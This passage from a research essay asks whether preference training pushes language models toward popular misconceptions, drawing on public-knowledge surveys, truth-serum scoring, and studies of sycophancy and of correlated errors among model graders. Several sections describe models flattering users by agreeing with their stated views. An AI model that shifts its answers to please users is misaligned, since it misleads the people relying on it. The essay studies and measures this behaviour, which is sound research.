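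The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020) counts "don't know" and refusals as incorrect. In 2018, 44% of Americans were right about lasers, 46% knew that electrons are smaller than atoms, and 50% were right about antibiotics. These percentages therefore don't show whether the false answers were more popular than the true ones.

Eurobarometer also gives results by country, which are more useful for this purpose because the more popular answer to the same question can be true in one country and false in another. On antibiotics, the true answer was ahead in 13 EU countries and the false one in the other 14. In Sweden, 81% of people answered correctly, compared with 23% in Greece. Across the EU, 55% rejected the claim that commercial interests are hiding a cure for cancer, but in seven countries more people believed it than rejected it.

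However, the six true/false statements that fewer than 60% of Europeans judged correctly are all false. People who tend to say "true" when unsure would produce this pattern, and a model with the same tendency would appear to share the public's misconceptions. Open questions, such as "How many people are there in the world?", avoid this problem.

The answer key needs checking too. Eurobarometer counts "true" as correct for the statement that the oxygen we breathe comes from plants. Ocean plankton produce roughly half of the world's oxygen, and many of them aren't plants, so a careful model could answer "false" and lose a point.

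### Economists and the public

Some researchers have surveyed experts and the public on the same propositions. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) compared samples of about 1,000 American households, interviewed in 2011 and 2012, with the University of Chicago panel of economists that Gürdal and Torul later used. Across 19 propositions, the share of economists who agreed differed from the share of households by an average of 35 percentage points. The differences tended to be largest where the economists agreed most with each other.

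| Proposition | Public who agree | Economists who agree |
|---|---|---|
| A small rise in the federal tax rate would increase revenue | 66% | 97% |
| It is hard to predict stock prices | 55% | 100% |
| The North American trade agreement (NAFTA) left Americans better off on average | 46% | 95% |
| "Buy American" policies help manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% |
| Taxing carbon cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 23% | 93% |

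On the last two, most of the public is wrong if the economists are right. NAFTA is less clear because another 15% of the public were uncertain, leaving about 38% who disagreed, so the economists' answer was still the more popular one. The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*, a later comparison modelled on this one, handles this problem by recording separately whether people have an opinion and, if so, whether they agree.

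Expert agreement is also weaker evidence of truth than a census or a laboratory result. Gürdal and Torul warn that matching the panel's most common answer isn't the same as being correct, especially when only a plurality of economists chose it. On "Buy American", 31% of the economists were uncertain. It would be safer to report results for the economics questions separately from results for questions about antibiotics.

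The public and the economists didn't always answer the same question. Sapienza and Zingales simplified the wording for the public, and the household version of their tax question mentioned the top income bracket, while the economists' version referred to the tax rate on ordinary income. People can also understand identical words differently. Telling people that nearly all experts prefer a carbon tax raised agreement only from 23% to 26%. When the researchers asked supporters of car standards whether they would switch if the government promised to offset a petrol tax with other tax cuts, only 17% said yes. Asked why not, 51% said they didn't trust the government to return the money. They may have been predicting what politicians would do, and an economist who expected the same might agree with them.

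### Whose belief the survey measures

The believed share can vary widely within one country. In the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018), 13% of Americans who scored in the bottom quarter on a science quiz were right about antibiotics, compared with 90% of those in the top quarter. If the quiz included the antibiotics question, as the Board's nine-question knowledge measure does, the overlap slightly exaggerates the contrast. The share can also vary widely between countries. According to *Science and Technology*, a chapter on public attitudes from the 2000s, 54% of Americans were right in 2004, compared with 18% of Russians and Chinese in surveys from around that time.

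Only the raters' beliefs directly affect training. Suppose a company hires raters in Sweden and a researcher tests the model against Greek public opinion. The researcher would classify the antibiotics question as majority-wrong, but most of the raters would probably choose the true answer, and training would push the model towards it. The test would find no pull towards popular beliefs even if every rater chose the answer they already believed.

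If the training signal comes from thumbs-up buttons, the relevant group is the users who ask the question, who may know less about it than the average person. The best solution is to ask the raters what they believe before they see any answers. A survey of the public is still needed to test whether the model repeats what most people believe, which could happen even if the raters are unrepresentative.

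### Log-odds and the regression

Changes in percentage points can be misleading, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability more when it is near 50%. Suppose training adds 1 to the log-odds of every true answer, popular or not. A model that was right on 50% of majority-right questions and 10% of majority-wrong ones would then be right on 73% and 23%. The gap would grow from 40 to 50 points, even though training did not favor popular answers.

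In log-odds, the invented example from the start of this section looks like this.

| Log-odds of the true answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-right questions | 1.39 | 2.44 | +1.06 |
| Majority-wrong questions | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Gap | 1.39 | 2.52 | +1.14 |

The gap still grows, so the finding doesn't depend on the scale. Believed shares make it possible to estimate how much of the change is due to truth and how much to popularity. Suppose 70% of people believe the true answer to each majority-right question, 30% believe it for each majority-wrong one, and everyone else believes the false answer. Writing the first section's equation for each answer and subtracting gives

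Δ_true − Δ_false = τ + γ·(S_true − S_false)

With only two answers, the false one loses exactly as much in log-odds as the true one gains, so the left side is twice the change in the table. The two groups therefore give

2.11 = τ + 0.4γ

−0.16 = τ − 0.4γ

The solution is τ = 0.98 and γ = 2.84. Training in this example rewards both truth and popularity, and an extra 10 percentage points of believed share adds 0.28 to the log-odds. A question set made up only of misconceptions would give only the second equation, which τ = 0 and γ = 0.4 also satisfy.

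Real questions have different believed shares, and popular answers also tend to appear more often in text. A regression can include both:

L = a + b₁·T + b₂·S + b₃·F + P·(c + τ·T + γ·S + φ·F)

L is the log-odds of an answer, and a is a separate constant for each question. T and S are truth and believed share, as before, and F is the logarithm of how often the answer appears in the training text. P is 0 before preference optimisation and 1 afterwards. The terms multiplied by P, called interactions, measure how the influence of truth, popularity and frequency changes during preference optimisation.

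The coefficient b₂ measures how strongly the model favoured popular answers before preference optimisation, and γ measures how much preference optimisation added to that tendency. A test of the finished model alone can estimate only their sum. Typicality bias would make φ positive, whereas preference training that favours popular beliefs would make γ positive even with F in the regression.

Such a test needs many questions. Suppose training changes whether the default answer is correct on a quarter of questions, some for the better and some for the worse. With 200 questions in each group, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 5 points, so a 14-point increase would be hard to attribute to chance. With 10 in each group, the standard error is about 22 points. The surveys above supply a few dozen questions, several of which overlap, so researchers would probably have to run their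 own survey.

### Harder questions

People often get a question wrong because the true answer is obscure or counterintuitive, and a model may find it hard for the same reason. If preference optimisation improves answers to easy questions but not hard ones, the accuracy gap between questions people usually get right and those they usually get wrong will grow, even if popularity has no influence on the model's answers.

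One remedy is to pair each majority-right question with a majority-wrong question on which the starting model is equally accurate, say between 60% and 70%. Researchers should choose the pairs using one batch of the model's answers and measure starting accuracy on a fresh batch. Otherwise some questions will qualify by luck, and their accuracy will move back towards its usual level regardless of the training.

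A researcher could also compare countries where different shares of people believe the true answer, for example by asking the same question about antibiotics in Swedish and in Greek. A model may be worse in Greek overall, so the comparison should include questions that most people in both countries get right. If the model is less accurate in Greek only on questions that Greeks usually get wrong, a general weakness in the language can't explain the difference.

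Researchers can also check whether a model can answer a question before offering it popular wrong answers. Abdallah and colleagues, who measured popularity by Wikipedia traffic, first asked their questions without any options. Llama 3 8B answered 336 of them correctly, but when the researchers added three wrong options more famous than the correct answer, it chose correctly on only 61% of the same questions. The model evidently had the information for many of the questions it then got wrong. But the multiple-choice format may have caused some of these errors, so researchers would also need to test the same 336 questions with obscure wrong options.

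### Famous myths and frequent answers

The best-known misconceptions may be the least useful test questions. For example, much of the text about humans using only 10% of their brains was written to deny the claim. A model can therefore answer correctly even if ratings generally favour popular errors. A question set full of famous myths would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Surveys can reveal errors that have attracted less attention. For example, probably few people have written articles denying that the world's population is over 10 billion. Researchers could also count how many passages in the training text assert each answer and how many reject it, then compare heavily debunked errors with the rest.

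People write down what they believe, so popular answers are usually also common in the text models learn from. A single cause can also make an answer both more popular and more common in text. The share of Americans who knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses rose from 25% in 1988 to 50% in 2018, and *Science and Technology* links the early part of the increase to a public health campaign. A campaign like that changes people's beliefs and also adds text for models to learn from.

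If the regression leaves out F, the coefficient on believed share will absorb the effect of frequency. Including a poor measure of F only partly solves this. For example, a program that counts documents mentioning both antibiotics and viruses counts claims and denials alike, so γ may still include some of the effect of frequency. The most informative questions are therefore those where the answer favored in text differs from the one most people believe. Carbon taxes may be one, because economists presumably write a large share of the detailed text about them, while only 23% of the public agreed with the economists.

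### Graders that make the same mistakes

Researchers often use a language model to grade thousands of answers. Such a grader tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, as Kim and colleagues found, and adding more graders helps less than it seems to.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often model judges err together. Their main group consisted of five open models, each used with two prompt styles, which gave ten judges. The judges chose the better of two answers in 1,133 pairs for which the dataset supplied a correct choice. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated. The equivalent number of independent judges is

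n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5.

The errors of stronger judges were even more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together are only as informative as about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Adjusting for how difficult each pair was for the open models barely changed the correlations between frontier models.

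Hossain and colleagues don't know the cause. When they trained three small models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. So preference optimisation alone didn't produce the pattern in these models, though commercial models go through far more training. Comparing two answers is also a different task from grading one against an answer key, so the 0.21 figure may not apply to factual grading.

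A grader's mistakes matter most when their rate changes between the two measurements. Suppose the grader in the invented example accepts 20% of popular errors as correct both before and after training. Measured accuracy on majority-wrong questions is 60% before training and 58% after, and the gap grows by 13.6 points instead of 14, so the finding still holds. But if training makes the false answers more convincing and the grader accepts 40% of them afterward, measured accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, and the gap grows by only 3 points.

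Short answers that a program can match against a checked key avoid most of this. When answers need interpretation, people should check a sample from before and after training, including plenty of popular errors, to find out how many of those errors the grader marks correct.

### Putting both sides to the model

A question can look neutral and still suggest an answer. For example, "Antibiotics kill viruses. Do you agree?" presents only one side, so a model that agrees with most statements would seem to believe the misconception. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, presents each side in a separate conversation. The user thinks that humans use only 10% of their brains in one conversation, and that they use most of their brains in the other. A model that agrees both times is siding with the user, while one that accepts one statement and rejects the other is giving the same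 view in both.

Buchan tested Llama 3 8B on 25 topics, sampling 20 answers to each statement. Seven topics counted as sycophantic, meaning the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Six were matters of taste, such as cats or dogs, and one was a common misconception about sugar. On settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, the model agreed with the false side less than 6% of the time.

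The model also agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than movies, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies. A one-sided test would have recorded the agreement as sycophancy. Buchan developed the method to check a technique meant to reduce sycophancy by altering a model's internal activations. The technique also reduced agreement with true statements about settled facts by 20%, which a test using only false statements would have missed.

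Used before and after preference optimisation, the method can separate two effects that look the same in a one-sided test. These figures are invented.

| The model agrees that antibiotics... | Before | After, if user agreement grows | After, if the popular error becomes the fixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill viruses | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Don't kill viruses | 60% | 90% | 30% |

Agreement with the false statement rises from 20% to 50% in both cases. Only the second row shows whether the model now agrees more with statements in general or has shifted towards the error.

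Buchan's study tested one small model and had no survey data on which of the misconceptions most people believe. Its main prompt also had the model act like a friend in casual conversation, which probably encouraged agreement. The method is a useful addition to a neutral open question but can't replace it, because even a two-sided test includes a user's opinion.

### When models influence the surveys

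The regression treats people's beliefs as a possible cause of a model's answers, but a model's answers can also change what people believe. If a popular chatbot told millions of people to wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, a later survey might find that most people thought they should wait. The chatbot would then appear to have learned a popular belief that it had helped to spread.

Between 2021 and 2024, the share of EU citizens who wrongly said that antibiotics kill viruses rose by 7 percentage points, and the share who overestimated the world's population rose by 9. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but the survey method also changed. The share of correct answers about antibiotics fell by at least 20 points in Portugal, Czechia, Belgium, Ireland and the UK, and Eurobarometer lists all five among the countries where the method changed completely. During the pandemic,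 people in some countries had filled in the survey online and could have looked up the answers.

Surveys from before ChatGPT avoid the problem. The American series runs from 1985 to 2018, and the households in the economics comparison answered in 2011 and 2012. In Eurobarometer's 2021 survey, 55% of EU citizens answered the antibiotics question correctly. Old figures can be out of date, but some beliefs change slowly. The share of Americans who answered the antibiotics question correctly stayed between 50% and 56% from 2001 to 2018.

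Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied how far language models and users could influence each other. In their mathematical model, a language model and a group of users try to estimate an unknown number. Users make their own noisy observations and also learn from the language model, which also learns from them. They treat the language model's estimate as independent evidence although it already includes their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

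Let λ₁ be the weight the language model gives each user's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the language model's. Each trip around the loop multiplies confidence carried over from earlier rounds by

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, early errors fade and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence grows so fast that new observations can no longer correct the early errors, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

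The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a wrong value means any value other than the exact truth, so the error could be tiny. Users' observations in the model are also correct on average, so it explains how chance errors become permanent, but not how a misconception most people already hold becomes stronger. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and other independent sources work against lock-in, and that people may trust an estimate less when it pools a larger group.

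They also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 users and an authority that could read all their beliefs. On four topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the users' beliefs ended up close together near one extreme. The simulations are weak evidence of how people would behave, because copies of one model played everyone and followed instructions about how far to trust the authority. None of the four topics had a factual answer to compare with the outcome.

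Qiu and colleagues then used WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year, to measure the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer model version. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. People may also ask about different things without changing their beliefs.

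In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this kind of influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was either 0 or 1. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a bias.

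Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT came out. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but mostly because both were closer to what eventually happened. After controlling for the outcome, a 10-point difference between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of 0.23 points, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.73. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule out a small influence.

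The timing made an effect even harder to find. Spiro took each question's first forecast after 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the three models whose forecasts he used came out later. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because they are unusually skilled and were much more accurate.

Spiro's data do contain weak evidence about the direction of influence. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd had overestimated the probability of technological events by 25 points on average, and the models later did the same. Across five subject areas, the crowd's earlier biases and the models' biases correlated at 0.87. ChatGPT can't have caused errors that people made before it existed, so models may have learned these biases from human text, or the same questions may have been hard for both. With only five subject areas, a correlation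 this high could also be due to chance (p = 0.053).

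## Using people's predictions of each other's answers

The tests in the previous section need an answer key, and for many questions nobody has one. A researcher may have only people's answers, and the majority could be wrong. One way around this is to ask each person for their own answer and a prediction of how many other people will give each answer. The predictions add information that a vote count lacks, because people who know an uncommon fact often know that it is uncommon.

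### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a scoring method of this kind in 2004 and called it the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person earns an information score for their answer and a prediction score for their forecast:

information score = ln(x_k/ȳ_k)

prediction score = Σ_j x_j·ln(y_j/x_j)

Here k is the answer the person gave, x_k is the share of people who gave it, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. In the second formula, y_j is this person's own prediction for answer j. The information score is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is zero when the person's predictions match the actual shares and negative otherwise.

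Suppose 65% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and everyone predicts that 75% will. (The capital is Harrisburg.) People who answer "yes" get an information score of ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14, and people who answer "no" get ln(0.35/0.25) = +0.34. Everyone also loses 0.02 for the slightly wrong forecast. Someone who forecast 90% would lose 0.23.

Under this arrangement, people in theory get the highest expected score by answering honestly, as long as everyone else does too. A woman who knows that the capital is Harrisburg will take her own knowledge as a sign that some other people know it. She therefore expects "no" to be more common than the others predict, so "no" has the higher expected score for her. The proof requires a large crowd whose members start from the same background assumptions. It doesn't show that the crowd's answers will be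 correct, because honest people can still be wrong.

Economists have since proposed many other mechanisms for getting honest answers when nobody can verify them. Lehmann (2024) reviews them and suggests that the simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same comparison to choose an answer rather than to pay people. Their rule selects the answer that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted. In the Philadelphia example, "no" gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so it is "surprisingly popular" and the rule selects it, even though 65% voted "yes".

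The argument for the rule uses two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. Suppose 90% of people would say "yes" in the first world and 60% in the second. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the "yes" share fall between 60% and 90%. In the actual world, 60% say "yes". That is a majority, but it is below the average prediction, so "no" is correct.

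Weighting votes by confidence is the more obvious remedy, but Prelec and colleagues prove that it can fail even when people are perfectly rational. They built two imaginary questions that produce identical votes and confidence but have opposite answers. The averages in the table's fourth row follow from their numbers.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
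|---|---|---|
| People who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters / "no" voters | 67% / 83% | 67% / 83% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by "yes" voters / "no" voters | 86% / 71% | 50% / 25% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

Only the predictions differ, so a reward model trained on the votes would give "yes" the same reward gap, ln 2 = 0.69, on both questions, however many people voted. Preference datasets normally record which answer a rater chose and perhaps how strongly they preferred it, but not the predictions needed to tell these two cases apart.

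Real respondents behaved much as the theory requires on the Philadelphia question. Most got it wrong. Those who said "yes" thought almost everyone would agree with them, while those who said "no" expected to be in the minority. The two groups were about equally confident.

### What the rule assumes

For the rule to work, an answer has to attract more votes when it is true than when it is false. Each person must have some evidence of their own, report it honestly, and have a reasonable idea of how other people would vote whether the answer is true or false. The crowd must also be large enough for the vote shares to be stable. Prelec and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the rule always picks the best answer given the crowd's evidence.

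Ideally, people weigh up both possible worlds when they predict the vote, but the outcome stays the same if they consider only the world they think more likely. Others may find the prediction too hard and guess 50%, which moves the result towards an ordinary majority vote. In the Philadelphia example, if more than 40% of people guessed 50% and the rest predicted 75%, the average prediction would fall below 65%. "Yes" would then be surprisingly popular, and the rule would return the same wrong answer as the majority.

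### How much better than a vote

Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 items. They asked several groups about state capitals, had dermatologists judge whether skin lesions were malignant, and had art professionals and laypeople estimate the prices of paintings. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on 80 general-knowledge questions.

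The art prices show how a majority can be worse than its members. Everyone knows that most paintings are cheap, so they lean towards a low price when unsure. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. A vote counts the shared knowledge once for each person, as if each had discovered it separately. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25% of the votes favoured one, instead of 50%. Ratings of chatbot answers could have the same problem, since a hundred raters who all heard about the 24-hour wait from television are repeating one piece of evidence.

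The weaker result on general knowledge suggests that the rule may also work less well on popular misconceptions. Those questions were answered by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who probably resemble hired raters more than dermatologists do. Their average prediction of other people's answers was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. The workers apparently had little idea how other people would answer, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

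The advantage is also hard to detect in a small study. In simulations where individuals were right 75% of the time, a majority vote was right 86% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right with large crowds. But a study with 50 questions and 30 respondents would have found a statistically significant advantage only 40% of the time.

### When the rule picks the wrong answer

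The rule can't recover a fact that nobody in the crowd knows. If a new law last week changed how police handle missing-person reports and no respondent has heard of it, both the votes and the predictions will reflect the old law. The rule also fails when the evidence people have seen is misleading, because it selects the answer that best fits that evidence.

This method can also promote a fringe belief. Suppose 20% of people believe a conspiracy theory, but hardly anyone discusses it openly, and people predict on average that 10% believe it. The theory is then surprisingly popular. Ideal respondents would have predicted better, but real ones may well underestimate how common a belief is when people keep it to themselves.

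Respondents can also manipulate the result by predicting a low share for the option they want to win, so that its actual share looks surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to their Truth Serum scores, so that a dishonest forecast costs them money.

### "Surprisingly likely" answers from a model

A language model's training text contains reports from many people, which makes it tempting to apply the same idea to a single model. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, scored each answer r to a question q by the ratio

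P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

The numerator is the probability of the answer after the question. The denominator is its probability after a bare question mark, which stands in for how likely that text is in general. The method chooses the answer whose probability the question raises by the largest factor, which may not be the most probable answer.

Goel's example is the question of which Dutch city has the government's headquarters. A model may favour Amsterdam because people write about it much more than about The Hague. With invented numbers, the model might give Amsterdam 50% and The Hague 30% after the question, but 1% and 0.1% after a vague prompt like "Which city?" Dividing the first probability by the second gives 50 for Amsterdam and 300 for The Hague, so the method picks The Hague.

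Goel tested the method on base versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. On TruthfulQA, it improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points over standard ways of choosing an answer. The gain was as high as 70 points in individual question categories, though some categories didn't improve. The models chose from the benchmark's lists, which average 7.6 answers per question, about 3.5 of them correct.

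However, the denominator measures how common a text is, and nobody in this procedure predicts what other people believe. The ratio should therefore help when a wrong answer wins because its words are common everywhere, as with Amsterdam. It should help less with a myth that people repeat mainly when asked the question. "Adam and Eve ate an apple" is rare outside discussions of Eden, so the question greatly raises its probability too. TruthfulQA's true answers also tend to be careful denials, and a method that penalises common phrases could favour them for their form. Since the models had no preference training, the result is not evidence about raters.

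### Asking models what most people think

Researchers can also ask a model both of Prelec's questions directly. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) showed each of 2,046 people some of 4,407 statements, and asked whether they agreed with each one and whether most other people would. They asked 35 models the same two questions about all the statements.

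One statement was "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Twelve of the 21 people who rated it agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but correctly predicted that most people would agree. On average, the models gave different answers to the two questions on only about 10% of statements, mostly aphorisms like this one.

The rest of the results suggest that a model's two answers usually match even when it disagrees with the majority, so the low figure probably doesn't arise only because models tend to share the majority's view. Nguyen and colleagues scored each model on how often its own view matched the human majority's and how often it predicted the majority's view correctly. The two scores were roughly equal in most models, and the combined score averaged 72%, so a typical model disagreed with the majority on about 28% of statements. If its two scores are equal and its two answers differ on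 10% of statements, it must have disagreed with the majority while predicting the majority's view correctly on about 5%. By this rough calculation, when a model disagreed with most people, it predicted their view correctly less than a fifth of the time and otherwise predicted that they would share its own.

Some of this is noise in the human data. Each statement had about 23 raters, so a 12-to-9 majority could easily have gone the other way with different people. If the raters' majority differed from the wider public's, a model that was right about the public would count as wrong on both questions. But the noise would have to be large to explain the whole pattern.

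The study also compared the combined scores with ratings on LMArena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. If users rewarded models for sharing majority views, the higher-rated models should have scored higher. Across 24 models the correlation was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.57, so the data fit anything from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had nearly the same score (78.4% and 76.8%), although users preferred GPT-4 in about 63% of comparisons. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model trained on example answers rather than preferences, scored 80.4%, about as high as the best version of GPT-4, so preference training is evidently not necessary for agreeing with the majority on these statements.

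None of this shows how models handle factual misconceptions, because the right answer was always whatever most people agreed on, and a saying about success has no independently correct answer.

### Judging which opinions are popular

Preference training could distort a model's estimates of public opinion as well as its own answers. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) used about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal disputes to measure how well models judge the popularity of views. They split the comments into single opinions, grouped equivalent opinions, and added up the votes for each group. Models then had to rank the views in a thread by popularity or pick the more popular of two.

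The models were worse at judging which views were popular when the prompt revealed what the user believed. In one check, GPT-4.1 compared random pairs of views from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. It picked the more popular view 77.4% of the time under a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a user's belief. Guessing would score 50%, so adding the belief removed more than a fifth of the model's advantage over chance. Sycophancy can thus affect what a model says other people think, as well as the opinion it gives as its own. Researchers who want a model's predictions about the public should therefore ask without revealing a view.

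There is less evidence that preference training caused the distortion than the paper's reception suggests. The experiments compare two prompts given to finished models, although the area chair, in the published peer review, credited them with showing that preference alignment distorts models' judgement of popularity. A reviewer suggested testing open models before and after preference alignment, and Mundada and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable but left it to future work. Nobody has yet shown that a model judges popularity less accurately after preference training than before it.

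Reddit votes measure belief only loosely. People upvote comments that are funny or posted early as well as those they agree with, and one reviewer pointed out that the site's users are disproportionately male.

The paper's main measure is whether a model mentions the range of views in a thread, which a model can do without knowing how many people hold each one. For example, a model that reports "some people think you must wait 24 hours" has covered that view, but a reader can't tell whether "some" means 5% or 70%. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat covering the range of views and knowing how common each one is as separate goals in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

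### A Truth Serum as a training reward

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, went further and used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train a model. The model receives a true/false question along with the user's opinion about it, and writes a group of answers. With each answer, it predicts what percentage of the group will answer "true". The Truth Serum scores are computed entirely from the group, so nobody has to supply correct answers or preferences. GRPO uses these scores as the reward and favours answers that score above their group's average.

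Suppose a user insists on the 24-hour wait, and six of ten answers agree while four disagree. If each answer comes with a prediction that eight of the ten will agree, agreement scores ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 and disagreement scores ln(0.4/0.2) = +0.69, so training makes disagreement more likely. If each prediction is an even split instead, agreement scores +0.18 and disagreement −0.22, so training makes agreement more likely. In both cases, the scores would be the same whether or not the user is right about missing persons.

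Mytsyk and colleagues prove three theorems to show that the first case is the typical one:

- The best prediction to report is the honest one, so a model that maximises its reward has nothing to gain by distorting its forecast.
- As the group grows very large, a sycophantic answer earns strictly less on average than an honest one, whatever fraction of the group is sycophantic.
- If the whole group follows some agreed answering rule that treats its members alike, it can't earn a higher information score than it would by answering truthfully.

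The theorems treat each sampled answer as a rational agent with a private signal and beliefs about the other answers. They also assume that an honest component of the model can be separated from the sycophancy that RLHF added. Finally, they assume that the model can't predict its own answers perfectly, because perfect predictions would make every information score ln 1 = 0. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that a model can't observe its own answer frequencies while writing a single answer. This seems plausible, but training on the prediction score rewards the model for predicting those frequencies more accurately.

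In their tests, the share of answers that flipped under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These results were about as good as those from training on the correct answers with the same algorithm. The method was also comparable to two earlier methods that need correct answers and better than a third, but it used considerably more computing power.

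The reasons for the improvement are less clear. When Mytsyk and colleagues dropped the prediction score, the improvement disappeared, and when they kept only the prediction score, sycophancy still fell, but by less. These results suggest that the method depends on forecasts, but a related method called the Peer Truth Serum worked without them. It rewards agreement more when the answer is rarer. A variant of the Bayesian Truth Serum designed for small groups did not work, even though it has the stronger guarantee for the group sizes used in training. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers causes the improvement. They tested four mechanisms on one dataset, so other explanations remain possible.

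This method is meant to reduce a model's tendency to agree with users, and it may not correct popular errors in the model's default answers. As Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge, it treats as honest whatever answer the model's earlier training left it most inclined to give. If that answer is the myth of the 24-hour wait, the reward would train the model to keep repeating it when a better-informed user objects. And if all ten answers repeat the myth, they all get the same information score, so the scores don't push the model toward the truth.

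### What the two questions can reveal about a default

Asking a model for its own answer and for its prediction of most people's answer is easy and needs no access to the training process. A survey has to supply the public's actual answer. If a survey has found that most people believe in the 24-hour wait, four results are possible.

| Model's own answer | Its prediction of most people's answer | Interpretation |
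|---|---|---|
| Report at once | Wait 24 hours | The model separates the facts from public opinion |
| Wait 24 hours | Wait 24 hours | It may be unable to separate them, or able to and still give the popular answer |
| Report at once | Report at once | It is right about the facts and wrong about the public |
| Wait 24 hours | Report at once | It is wrong about both, so it isn't copying its own estimate of public opinion |

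A pull towards popular belief would produce the second result, but so would pretraining text that repeats the myth, or ignorance of police procedure. The first result doesn't rule out an effect of preference training, because a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time may have given it 95% of the time before that training.

Asking both questions before and after preference optimisation would narrow the possible explanations. Suppose a model correctly predicts the public's answer 90% of the time at both stages, but the share of its own answers that endorse the myth rises from 20% to 55%. A lost ability to tell the popular answer from the true one would poorly explain that rise, so something in that stage of training must have pushed the model towards the popular answer. The cause could still be the raters' beliefs, the popular answer's familiar wording, or a reward model that learned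 the myth in its own pretraining.

The question about other people should also name a population. Wu and Bodhwani use a hypothetical example to show that a model can match the overall average while getting every subgroup backwards. On the antibiotics question, for example, a model that swapped Sweden's 81% of correct answers with Greece's 23% would still get their simple average, 52%, right.

A researcher also cannot replace the crowd with many samples from one model. Prelec's argument depends on each respondent bringing a little evidence, as someone who grew up in Harrisburg might, but a model's samples all come from the same weights. If the model gives the myth 90% of the time, more samples will only measure that rate more precisely, and a surprisingly popular answer among them would show that the model had incorrectly predicted how often it gives each answer. Sampling from several companies'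 models helps less than one would hope, because they share many of their errors. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, which found that polling models in this way gave no consistent gain in accuracy and could amplify shared misconceptions.

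## Experiments that change the training signal

Raters' beliefs, familiar wording or pretraining could each make a popular error more common in a model's answers. To find out which did, researchers have to change one part of the training signal, such as the reward or the raters, and see whether the model's default answer changes. The cheapest experiments need no training, and the most expensive need several groups of paid raters. All of them can use the same neutral questions, with verified answers and survey data on what share of people believe each answer.

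### Scoring matched answers

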